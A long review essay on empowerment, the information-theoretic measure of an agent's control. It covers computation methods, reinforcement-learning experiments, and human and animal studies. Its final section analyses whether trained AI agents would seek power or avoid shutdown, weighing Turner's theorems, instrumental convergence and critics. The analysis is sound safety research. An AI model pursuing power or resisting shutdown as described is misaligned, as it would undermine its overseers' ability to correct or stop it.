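The yoked dog's empowerment over the shock would still be zero if every shock lasted exactly five seconds and the dog could predict when it would end. Empowerment therefore separates control from prediction, which many of the stress experiments could not do. But the dog can still move its head, so its empowerment would be above zero if the measure included head position.

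### Why exact calculation becomes infeasible

With five possible moves, there are 5ⁿ sequences of n moves, which is nearly 10 million for ten moves and about 30 billion for fifteen. If results are partly random, counting them is not enough, and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm is needed to find the best action probabilities. It starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly raises the probabilities of the actions whose results differ most from the average result. For the panel with three buttons, the probabilities change from a third each to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and then to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. The mutual information rises from 0.67 to 0.80 and then 0.89 bits, and approaches 1 bit with more rounds.

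The algorithm goes through all the sequences and results in every round, and starts again for each new state. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes it as too slow for a robot to use while operating. The algorithm also needs the probability of every result, which an agent that sees the world through a camera does not have. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) reduces the work by trying only a sample of the sequences, but its method applies only where results are not random.

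Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to estimate empowerment from experience. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much uncertainty about the actions the result removes. They train a neural network, the decoder, to estimate which actions the agent took from the state before and the state after. If q(A|S′) is the probability the decoder gives to the actions that the agent really took, then:

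I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(A|S′)

If the agent whose two results are swapped 10% of the time uses both actions equally often, H(A) is 1 bit. A perfect decoder assigns a probability of 0.9 to the action that usually produces the observed result, and the right-hand side is then 0.53 bits, the true value. A decoder that assigns 0.7, which is too low, yields 0.36 bits, and one that assigns 0.99, which is too high, yields 0.32 bits.

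A poor decoder can only make the estimate too low, which is why researchers call the formula a variational lower bound. Training alternates between improving the decoder and adjusting p(A) to favour actions that the decoder can identify. Training needs only examples of actions and their results, not the probabilities that govern the environment. But the agent may undervalue a place because the decoder has little data from it.

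### Counting skills instead of actions

A fixed sequence of actions is a poor way to measure control over something like a moving ball, because the agent cannot adjust to what the ball does. Skill-discovery methods replace the sequence with a skill, which is a way of responding to events. Training works roughly like this:

1. The program picks a skill number at random.
2. The agent's policy, the rule that selects its actions, uses this number together with what the agent currently senses.
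3. A classifier tries to identify the number from the states the agent reaches.
4. The agent earns more reward the more confidently the classifier picks the right number.

The agent therefore learns to produce different results for different numbers. If the agent has eight equally likely skills and the classifier can always tell them apart, the agent has at least 3 bits of empowerment.

Effective empowerment is how much control an agent's learned skills give it from a given state. Potential empowerment, defined by Klyubin and colleagues' formula, is the most control the state allows. Effective empowerment can be below this maximum because the agent may not have learned the best skills.

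### Agents with no task

Researchers can use empowerment as the only reward or as a bonus on top of the reward for a task. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

reward = λ × intrinsic reward + (1 − λ) × task reward

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the agent has no task at all.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) trained agents this way in much larger environments than earlier papers had. One policy moves the agent to a promising state, and a second then carries out a random skill from there. The first policy's reward is an estimate of that state's empowerment, based on how well the classifier can identify the skills.

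One of the environments was a version of Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. After a billion steps of training, the agents typically unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per attempt, although they earned no reward for doing so. The best earlier result for agents trained only on an intrinsic reward was about 5.5 achievements. The agents also learned to avoid or kill enemies, and early in training some built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. Agents that earned a reward only for staying alive learned to survive but not to make more complex items.

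In simulations, a four-legged robot called an ant walked to the middle of its arena, where it had the most room to move in any direction. When the researchers measured empowerment only over the position of a ball, the ant walked to the ball instead, and its skills kicked the ball in different directions. A robot gripper similarly moved close to some blocks and stayed there until its skills knocked them around. Agents trained with Mohamed and Rezende's method mostly stood still in the ant's arena.

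These results show that the reward can produce complex behaviour without a task. But the researchers helped the agents in Crafter by measuring empowerment only over the items the agents carried. An agent rewarded for control over its possessions can be expected to collect things, so this result is weaker evidence that empowerment in general leads agents to gather resources. The restriction may also have given these agents an advantage over the earlier ones.

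### Learning empowerment from recordings

The skill method requires an agent to try out its skills, which is slow or risky for a real robot. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) instead estimated empowerment from recordings of past behaviour. The recordings do not show which skill, if any, the recorded agent was carrying out, so the researchers trained a model to predict where each new skill would lead, by combining short recorded steps into longer paths.

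The empowerment estimates looked sensible. In a maze, they were highest at the junctions, low in dead ends, and dropped sharply at the entrances to teleporters that sent the agent to a random place. When a simulated ant played with a ball, the estimate rose as the ant approached the ball, fell sharply when the ant kicked it away, and rose again as the ant caught up. The true values are too hard to compute in these environments, so the researchers could only check whether the estimates matched their expectations.

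They then used the estimates as a bonus for agents that had to reach goals without earning any reward along the way. The bonus sped up learning and raised success rates in five combinations of task and recorded data. In the others, it made little difference. They reduced the bonus to zero by halfway through training because this worked better than keeping it constant, so the bonus seems to help mainly early in training.

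### Staying in a comfort zone

An agent that seeks only control may never leave a place where it already has some. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, put agents in a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. Each agent started in a corner and had to get through a narrow gap to reach the rest of the grid. In 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed where it started. It never died but discovered almost nothing.

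This experiment was a hard test for empowerment. It used a horizon of one step, so the measure could not reflect the extra space beyond the gap. The agent also had to learn how its environment worked, and its model initially assigned equal probability to every result of an untried action. All actions in an unexplored cell therefore appeared to have the same effect, which made the cell's estimated empowerment zero. A second agent, which learned its own description of the grid from images, explored the whole starting corner but still did not get through the gap.

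Garg and colleagues gave every step a bonus equal to the highest empowerment that the agent reached anywhere on the same path. An agent can then visit a junction and continue into a side corridor without losing the bonus. If they had instead added each state's own empowerment to the reward, the agent would have lost reward whenever it left a state with high empowerment.

Agents with curiosity bonuses avoid the comfort zone because they are rewarded for learning or novelty rather than control. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016), for example, rewards an agent for gaining information about how its environment works, while other bonuses reward it for reaching states it has rarely visited. These bonuses shrink as a place becomes familiar, whereas empowerment can stay high there indefinitely. However, an agent rewarded for novelty may never leave a television that shows random static,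 because the images are always new. The static adds nothing to empowerment because the agent cannot influence it. In the grid with lava, the agent rewarded for gaining information discovered the most states but often slipped on the ice and died. Combining this reward with empowerment led to more discoveries per death.

### Fixating on a controllable object

An agent that maximizes empowerment does not get stuck watching random static, but Belikov (2026) argues in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that it could get stuck on a switch with many settings. If a single action can set a dial to any of 1,000 positions, the agent has about 10 bits of empowerment next to the dial, compared with 5.93 bits for five steps on an open grid. A robot with a notebook could similarly earn reward by writing random symbols, since each symbol is a lasting record of what it did. Two agents could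 also reward each other by exchanging meaningless messages, as long as each reply depended on the message before it.

The problem can be worse when positions vary continuously. An agent that can place an object anywhere along a metre has about 10 bits of empowerment if its sensor is accurate to a millimetre, and about 20 bits if it is accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. With perfect accuracy and no randomness, its empowerment is infinite. Researchers therefore add noise to the sensor or the actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds it to the sensor.

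Ji and colleagues encountered this problem when they measured empowerment over all 42 variables describing the ant and the ball. One version of their method learned tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart but that achieved nothing. Limiting the measure to fewer variables helped.

Belikov proposes an experiment in which agents have a limited supply of energy. Every action would use some, and an agent's actions would become unreliable when its energy ran low. Its empowerment would then fall even next to the dial, so it would have to leave and recharge. Belikov does not report testing this.

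### Choosing the horizon and the sensors

The choice of horizon can change which situations look best. An agent in the middle of a locked 3-by-3-cell room can make all five moves, so over one step it has as much empowerment as an agent in an open field. Over two steps it has less, because it can reach only 9 cells, compared with 13 in the field.

A short horizon can also miss control that depends on a combination of actions. Belikov gives an example in which an agent enters 0 or 1 twice, and the result is 1 only if the two entries differ. Neither entry alone provides any information about the result, so the information from single steps adds up to zero. Over two steps, the agent determines the result and has 1 bit of empowerment.

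Very long horizons cause a different problem. In a maze with 100 connected cells, an agent with 100 steps can reach every cell from anywhere, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits in every cell. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one place to another.

Between these extremes, short and long horizons generally lead to different actions, as *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out. For example, walking down a dead-end corridor to fetch a key reduces what an agent can do in the next few steps but increases what it can do later.

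Empowerment also depends on what the agent's sensors register. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push to their grid. When the agent's sensor registered the box's position, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits close to it. When the sensor registered only the agent's own position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could still push the box. In another 2005 paper, also called *Empowerment*, they explain that they measure control only through an agent's own sensors so that no outsider has to decide which effects matter.

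In practice, researchers often decide which variables to include in the measure. Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst in Crafter because an agent with full control over its health would also have skills that reduced it. The ability to injure oneself at will adds as much to empowerment as the ability to heal oneself at will, since the formula counts distinguishable results whether or not they are good. Empowerment does not require a goal, but an agent's designers still influence what it does when they choose its horizon and sensors.

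## Does empowerment explain what animals and people do?

An agent trained to maximise empowerment seeks situations in which its actions can reliably have many different effects. If animals and people have a similar drive, the empowerment formula should predict which situations they prefer and how strongly. Researchers have compared its predictions with what people do in games, causal puzzles and gambling tasks. The older findings on choice and stress provide a second test.

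### A game of combining elements

In the online game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to try to make a new one. Fire and earth make lava, for example. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players. The players earned nothing, but on average they made 158 attempts and found 51 of the 720 elements.

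The researchers scored each element by how many others it could help to make. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one. These counts rank elements in the same order as channel capacity would, although they are not capacities themselves. If a player can combine an element with any other, "human" has 84 possible results, including failure, which gives log₂ 84 ≈ 6.4 bits, while "alien" has two, which gives 1 bit.

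Players do not know the recipes in advance, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict what each combination would make from the meanings of the words. They compared each attempt with a random one the player could have made instead. Predicted empowerment had a weight of 0.38 in explaining players' choices, compared with 0.22 for a preference for rarely used elements. Players were also more likely to continue after making an element with many uses.

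A failed combination adds no empowerment, so players who seemed to seek empowerment may mostly have wanted their combinations to work. When the researchers compared successes only with successes and failures only with failures, the weight of empowerment was 0.08. This analysis used the game's real recipes, so the two weights are not directly comparable, but the effect of empowerment seems much smaller once success is held constant.

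In another experiment, 97 people played a simplified version of the game, and 98 played the same version with scrambled pictures and nonsense names. Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 in the first group and −0.05 in the second. People therefore need to know something about the elements to seek out the useful ones, but we cannot tell from this why they seek them, because someone who only wants to collect as many elements as possible also needs elements with many uses.

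### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, let adults and children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal or showing them a score. They compared each player's progress with three measures:

- Entropy measures how many different states the player visited, and how evenly.
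- Information gain measures how new the player's experiences were, with less credit for repeats.
- Empowerment is the one-step channel capacity between the player's actions and the next state, estimated from the player's own experience and added up over all states.

Adults and children who unlocked more achievements had higher entropy and empowerment, but not consistently higher information gain. Players can raise their information gain by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. Entropy rose quickly, then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily.

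The link with empowerment follows largely from how the researchers calculated empowerment. They treated untried actions as having random results, which gives an unexplored state almost no empowerment. A player who makes a pickaxe and mines stone discovers new states in which actions have different effects, so the player's achievements and empowerment rise together, whatever the player wants. Two kinds of trained agent, one rewarded for finding new information and the other for unlocking achievements, had higher empowerment than the children even though neither was rewarded for empowerment. The agents' empowerment may have been higher partly because they played for a million steps.

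### Machines that make stars

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, separated control from variety more directly. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that changed the size of a star. The first always produced the same size. The second produced a large, medium or small star depending on which slot the star went into. The third produced the three sizes at random. The second machine gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment over size. The first gives none because its result never changes, and the third gives none because the user cannot influence the result.

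When asked which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, 75% of adults and 49% of children picked the controllable and varied machine, which had 1.58 bits of empowerment. But people who have to make different things need a machine like this whether or not they enjoy control, so choosing a machine to play with is a better test of whether they enjoy it. For play, 59% of adults still picked this machine, but only 31% of children did, which is about the rate expected by chance. Children may enjoy surprises more. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* cites earlier research that found children more likely than adults to seek out uncertainty.

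In a second study, one machine let people control the size of a star while its brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. Both machines give 1.58 bits of empowerment, so empowerment alone gives no reason to choose one over the other. Most children and adults understood what each machine let them control and chose according to their goal, picking the size machine to make things bigger and the brightness machine to make things brighter.

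Younger children may want to find out what they can do. In *Are two-year-olds intrinsically motivated to explore their own competence?* (Fascendini, Zhao and Vélez, 2025), parents guided their child's hand with one toy and took turns with another. The 49 two-year-olds could then play on their own, and in 62% of trials they went first to the toy their parent had guided them in using. They might have wanted to see whether they could work it themselves, or to have a turn with a toy they had not yet used alone.

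### Is learning about causes the same as gaining empowerment?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, a co-author of the study with the star machines, argues that learning about causes and gaining empowerment are closely related. On a common philosophical account, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. People therefore discover causes by looking for actions whose results vary systematically, and such actions carry information about later outcomes. She concludes that an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment, and that increasing empowerment makes the model more accurate.

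In *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Dai and Gopnik (2025) tested whether people who seek control also learn more. About 40 adults combined objects to discover a hidden rule. An increase of one standard deviation in a combination's empowerment raised the odds of choosing it by 49%, compared with 12% for information gain and 10% for entropy. Only the tendency to choose empowering combinations predicted how well people later answered questions about the rule.

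In a second experiment, another 40 adults tested which features of an object activated a detector. This time information gain predicted learning as well, but the researchers had changed how they measured it. Their first measure rewarded novelty, much like that of Lidayan and colleagues, while the second calculated how far a test would narrow down a list of known possibilities. Information gain may therefore matter more to human exploration than the Crafter results suggest. Participants in both experiments could earn a bonus for correct answers, so they had a practical reason to seek control.

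Gopnik's claim is too strong if empowerment means the channel capacity that Klyubin and colleagues defined, because channel capacity depends on what an agent's actions can do, not on what the agent knows. For example, reading a car's manual does not change what the pedals do. It may increase the driver's effective empowerment, which Ji and colleagues define by the set of policies an agent has. But causal knowledge does not always increase even effective empowerment, since a person can learn what causes eclipses without gaining any influence over them. An agent can also gain empowerment without better knowledge, for example by walking out of a corner. The claim is more convincing for things that people can change, such as toys and tools.

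Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, adapted the empowerment formula to knowledge by replacing actions on the world with changes to a person's own model of it. Seventy participants investigated how flasks affected one another, choosing at each step how much detail to see. Fine detail distinguished more values but was noisier. The new measure best predicted the level of detail people chose, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask and property they changed. However, the researchers calculated the new measure from the goals that each model would let a person reach, so it describes useful knowledge, not a liking for control regardless of goals.

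### Gambling rooms and the one-step formula

The experiments by Mistry and Liljeholm, in which people preferred rooms whose slot machines gave different colours when the average pay was equal, are also a test of one-step empowerment. The mutual information between the machine A and the colour O is:

I(A; O) = Σ p(a) Σ P(o|a) log₂[P(o|a) / P(o)]

If the player uses both machines equally often, each p(a) is ½ and the overall probability of a colour, P(o), is the average for the two machines. The formula then becomes the Jensen-Shannon divergence. One-step empowerment is the highest mutual information that any p(a) can give, so it is never lower than the divergence. For the two machines that differed in the experiment, equal use gives the highest mutual information, and both measures are 0.7 bits. The measures can differ if one machine is less reliable than the other. For example, if one machine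 always gives blue and the other gives blue or red with equal probability, the divergence is 0.311 bits and empowerment is 0.322 bits, which the player reaches by using the second machine 40% of the time.

Mistry and Liljeholm's results do not show that people gave up money for control, although the researchers suggest that they did. In some rounds, one type of machine paid $2.30 on average and the other $1.60. The researchers valued a room with one of each at $1.95, the average of the two. But a participant in that room could always choose the better machine and earn $2.30, the same as in a room with two $2.30 machines. In these rounds, participants' choices between these two rooms did not differ reliably from chance, which is what we would expect from people who cared only about money. They strongly preferred the mixed room to a room with two $1.60 machines, which also makes financial sense.

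The preference in rounds with equal pay is harder to explain by money alone, but participants may have wanted insurance against changes in the tokens' values. The values changed every few rounds, always after participants had committed to a room, and a player in the mixed room could respond by switching machines. Participants may have wanted this option even though it earned them almost nothing extra in these rounds and the money was imaginary. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might weaken or disappear if the values stayed fixed.

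Giovanni and Liljeholm used a similar task with 133 people who were using or had used stimulants, opioids, sedatives or alcohol. People who had stopped using stimulants such as cocaine at least three months earlier preferred rooms that gave them control, but those who had used them within the past month did not. Among the people who had stopped, a model with a bonus for control fitted better than one with a bonus for any free choice (scores of 63.8 and 66.8, where lower is better). Among current users, the two models fitted about equally well (67.9 and 67.6).

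How long people had abstained did not predict what share of the available money they won in controllable rooms. Current users therefore seemed able to use control but less inclined to seek it. Stimulants may reduce the value of control through their effects on dopamine, or people who value control may find it easier to quit. The study compared different people at one time, so its results fit either explanation. Participants also knew they would learn each colour's value only after picking a room, so control again had a practical use.

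### Stress and unreliable actions

Empowerment fits the basic stress experiments well, because empowerment over the shock predicted later escape in dogs and male rats. It accounts less well for the effects of the animals' brains and experience. Female rats had the same empowerment as males, but it did not protect them. Rats that had once controlled shocks were still protected during later shocks they could not stop, even though their empowerment over those shocks was zero. The stress response seems to depend on the brain's estimate of control, which can differ from the animal's actual control.

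People are also less willing to exert effort when they have less control, as expected. In *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability*, the odds of accepting an effortful task were about 2.2 times as high in controllable blocks as in uncontrollable ones. But people who care only about rewards should also work less when their effort no longer affects what they get.

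The experiments by Munuera and colleagues are a more demanding test, because the reward did not favour free choice. Empowerment depends on which outcome we measure it over, so the table gives it for both the image that appeared and the reward. The last three rows come from a second group of people.

| Condition | Empowerment over the image | Empowerment over the reward | Chose the free option |
|---|---|---|---|
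| Every image pays half the time | 1 bit | 0 bits | 65% |
| One free image always pays, the other never | 1 bit | 1 bit | 66% |
| Images pay equally, no swaps | 1 bit | 0 bits | 69% |
| Images pay equally, 15% of trials swapped | 0.39 bits | 0 bits | about 67% |
| Images pay equally, 30% of trials swapped | 0.12 bits | 0 bits | about 64% |

If people wanted empowerment over the reward, they should have been indifferent in four of the five conditions. Swaps also reduced empowerment over the image far more than they reduced the preference, which makes sense only if people value a little control almost as much as a lot. The results fit better if people valued picking an image, whatever happened next. Their empowerment over the pick itself was 1 bit in every condition, which means little more than that they had two options.

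### Working keys, trivial effects and unwanted options

The pigeons' preference for three working (green) keys and one dead (red) key over one working key and three dead ones is also hard to explain with empowerment. On both displays, a bird could peck green to get food or red to get none, so it had 1 bit of control over food. If we count which key it pecked, it had 2 bits on both displays.

People also like choices with trivial effects, such as picking between two cards with the same chance of winning. The formula can account for this if the card's colour counts as an outcome, but if every visible difference counts, a dial with 1,000 positions should be far more attractive than a choice between two meals. The formula also does not explain why people press a key that often makes a light flash more than one that rarely does. Both keys are available before and after each press, so neither press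 leads to a situation with more empowerment.

Avoiding a choice is the clearest conflict with the formula. Unless a new option changes what the other actions do, adding it can't reduce empowerment, because the calculation can give it a probability of zero. An agent that maximised empowerment would then have no reason to remove the option. Yet pigeons avoided a tempting key, and many people in the German survey avoided an extra choice between lotteries.

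### Can noise, longer horizons or learning repair the theory?

Imprecise pecking might explain the pigeons' preference, but it would not make empowerment differ between the two displays. Suppose one peck in five lands on a random key. With three working keys, aiming at green yields food with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × ¾ = 0.95, and aiming at red yields it with probability 0.15. With only one working key, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.05, so the chances of no food are 0.15 and 0.95, the same two numbers as the chances of food with three. Empowerment is therefore equal, because reliably avoiding food counts as much in the formula as reliably getting it.

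The displays do differ in empowerment if the bird can also refuse to peck, which guarantees no food. Empowerment is then about 0.86 bits with three working keys and 0.69 bits with one. But three working keys also bring food more often, so a bird that cared only about food would prefer them too.

Researchers could instead count only the different ways of getting food. Three working keys then give 1.58 bits and one gives 0 bits. But counting this way adds a goal to a measure that is supposed to work without one. It also predicts that more working keys are more attractive, but pigeons' preference does not reliably grow with the number of working keys.

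A longer horizon can explain why an animal keeps an option it rarely uses, since its needs may change, but not why it avoids an option. An unused option does not reduce empowerment over any number of steps, so explaining avoidance requires a separate penalty for deciding or for resisting temptation. Effective empowerment might help if a tempting key made a pigeon unable to carry out its plan. But once the tempting key gave very little food, the pigeons mostly ignored it and pecked the green key, and they still preferred not to have the tempting key there.

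The most promising fix is to suppose that animals learn the value of control from the rewards it brings. For example, food and water might each be worth either 0 or 2 to an animal, with equal probability and independently of each other. If two levers both give food, the animal gets an average value of 1. If one gives food and the other water, the animal can choose whichever it wants more. It then gets 2 unless it wants neither, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is ¾ × 2 = 1.5. After enough experience like this, settings where different actions have different results could become attractive in themselves.

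Learning could also explain why people like choices that make no difference, if these resemble choices that have led to rewards in the past. An animal could also learn to avoid an option that causes trouble. But its preferences would then depend on its history of rewards, so two animals with the same empowerment could want different things. A learned preference should also fade if control stops being useful, though it might fade too slowly for a short experiment to detect.

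### Mechanism, description or analogy?

For empowerment to be a biological mechanism, the brain would have to estimate something close to channel capacity, and changing that estimate would have to change what the animal wants. Some brain scans are consistent with part of this. Mistry and Liljeholm cite a study in which activity in the right parietal lobe rose with the divergence between actions, but the study did not measure whether people preferred higher divergence. Giovanni and Liljeholm cite another in which the preference for control was related to activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps assign value to options. These are correlations, and a brain could produce them without calculating empowerment, by learning what its actions do and which settings have led to reward.

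At present, "biological empowerment" works as a description in some settings. It measures how much control an animal or a gambler has, and often predicts which option they will prefer, but not how strongly. The term is only an analogy when applied to pigeons that like extra keys, or to anyone who enjoys a choice without consequences.

A gambling task with fixed token values could test whether people's preferences match empowerment. Blue and red tokens would be worth the same. One room would have a button that always gives blue and a button that always gives red. The second and third rooms would have these two buttons plus an extra one, which always gives blue in the second room and gives blue or red at random in the third. All three rooms have 1 bit of empowerment, so people who value empowerment should be indifferent between them, while people who just like having options should prefer the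 rooms with three buttons.

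## Does an evolved drive for control show that trained agents will seek power?

Empowerment predicts only some of what animals and people prefer, but the argument from evolution needs only a looser idea. If control is useful for many goals, a process that rewards success may also produce a liking for control. Evolution may have done this to people, and training might do it to AI systems. The argument has five steps:

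1. Control helps an agent to reach many different goals.
2. Evolution therefore made control rewarding, so animals and people now value it for its own sake.
3. Training also selects for success, often across many tasks.
4. Trained agents will therefore come to value control too.
5. Some of them will extend this to power over people.

The first step is a form of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead." An agent that plans well could therefore seek control only as a means, without liking it. The comparison with evolution adds that selection can make an agent want a useful means for its own sake.

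### Why do most goals favour open options?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the first step mathematically. In a simple case, an agent chooses between an action that leads to a single end state and one that leads to a choice of three. Suppose the rewards for the four end states are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second action is best in three quarters of draws. If the single end state is shutdown, the agent has a reason to avoid it under most goals.

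Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward the agent could get from there if it acted perfectly, taken over many possible reward functions:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest total reward available from state s, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer change. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

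If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single end state is worth ½ on average and the best of three is worth ¾. The chance that the second action is best is also ¾, but the two numbers match only by coincidence. With rewards between 0 and 10, the best of three would be worth 7.5 on average, and the chance would still be ¾.

The general theorems rely on swapping rewards between outcomes and do not need the rewards to be independent. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and values these at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. Whatever the three values are, most ways of assigning them favour staying alive.

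One of the theorems holds for every discount rate, but only where the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, a condition that is rarely met. Another covers many more environments but assumes an agent that maximizes only its average reward over the very long run. Such an agent tends to avoid shutdown because shutdown would leave it in a single state forever.

An action that leads to a state with more power is not always better. Turner and colleagues give an example where one action leads to a state with power ¾ and another to a state with power ⅔. The first state gives access to one more end state, but going there is a detour for most reward functions, so the second action is best for two thirds of all reward functions.

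### How is this kind of power different from empowerment?

Empowerment counts the results an agent can reliably produce after a fixed number of steps, whereas Turner and colleagues' measure averages the reward it could collect along the way. Suppose two canteens serve pasta or rice at lunch and again at dinner. Customers must have the same dish at both meals in the first canteen but can choose each time in the second. Empowerment over the most recent meal is 1 bit in both canteens, after lunch and after dinner. But if each dish at each meal is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, the best available pair is worth 1.23 on average in the first canteen and 1.33 in the second.

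Both measures can overvalue differences that do not matter. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, even if the agent does nothing there but count sheep. Similarly, the dial with 1,000 positions gives an agent high empowerment over something trivial.

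A sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. If it does, the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do, and so no longer supports the argument that it will avoid shutdown. Russell's point about coffee doesn't depend on the number of states, because a robot whose goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to keep running in any case.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

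The 2019 theorems concern optimal policies, which earn the highest possible reward, but Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A training process is retargetable if changing which outcomes earn the reward can change which outcomes the trained agent brings about.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so if the reward depends on the final screen, most choices of reward favour leaving. An early algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the room, so no choice of reward could make it leave. An algorithm that explores well can learn to go wherever the reward is. They therefore expect trained agents to become more likely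 to seek power as training methods improve.

But their result counts possible rewards, and developers do not choose rewards at random. Thorstad gives the example of a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values they place on the two outcomes would make them a robber, but that does not mean they could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to their options would not make them more likely to commit a crime either.

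Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warn that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli add that an agent may not end up pursuing the reward it was trained on. The theorems are therefore a reason to check for power-seeking, but they do not show how likely a particular training process is to produce it.

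### When would training teach an agent to like options?

In the case with four end states, the ¾ probability describes the uncertainty of someone who does not know the agent's goal. The agent itself may have a definite goal, and if that goal is the single end state, the other three are useless to it. An animal's needs, however, change over time, which is why Mistry and Liljeholm think a preference for control could have evolved.

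Training can put an agent in the same position as the animal. Suppose that in each round one of the four end states is chosen at random as the target, and the agent finds out which one only after its first action. The agent will succeed a quarter of the time if it first moves towards the single end state and three quarters of the time if it moves towards the other three, so training would quickly favour moving towards the three. If the agent instead found out the target before moving, training would teach it to go straight there.

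To test whether the first kind of training produces a liking for options, researchers could then tell the agent the target in advance and let it reach the target by either action, with the same effort and certain success. An agent that used options only as a means should be indifferent, while one that had come to like them should still prefer the action that offers more options. That preference might be only a habit, so researchers would also need to check whether it lasted through further training in which extra options never helped.

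People may learn to like control from the rewards it brings, rather than inherit the liking through evolution. This would strengthen the comparison with trained agents in one way, because they also learn from rewards. But people might learn the liking through features of the brain that these agents lack.

### Is training like natural selection?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that the comparison fails because evolution and training select for different things. Animals had to compete for resources, so natural selection gave them drives to acquire resources and dominate rivals. Developers and users select AI systems for usefulness, which Heylighen expects to make them submissive and too eager to please. A language model also has no body to maintain and takes no steps to protect its power supply.

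This is a good reason not to expect a language model to have an animal's whole set of drives. But Heylighen goes too far in claiming that nothing in AI training could produce a desire for power. Heylighen also describes reinforcement learning as a faster form of the trial and error that underlies evolution, in which successful responses become more common. If an agent completes more tasks when it gains extra access or avoids interruption, training can reinforce those actions even though the developers only wanted a useful assistant.

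Heylighen also argues that no agent could compute a complete measure of value for realistic situations, which would rule out instrumental convergence. But an agent can learn that money or a password is often useful without computing the value of everything, and Turner and Tadepalli's result does not require perfect calculation either.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues more directly from evolution. He expects AI systems themselves to undergo natural selection, which would give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, depending partly on how far someone directs it. Developers who test models and decide which to keep are more like breeders than a wild environment.

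The Quillette essay accepts that natural selection can produce selfish creatures in software as well as in biology. It considers this mechanism better established than instrumental convergence, which depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked. The comparison with evolution would therefore be much stronger if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete for computing power without developers choosing between them.

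### Is power worth the cost?

Even if power is useful to have, it may not be worth pursuing. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help most people pursue their goals, but few try to become billionaires because of the time it takes and the risk of failure. Similarly, if an agent only wants to deliver milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the delivery.

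Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to favour either one. Over a series of choices, however, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later. The agent also tends to leave less to chance and to protect its current desires from change. But having more choices later is different from having resources or power, and more options can take more effort to choose from or cause resentment in others.

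Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the claim that agents will seek power. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose an option that allows everything another does and more. This applies to survival, because a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died.

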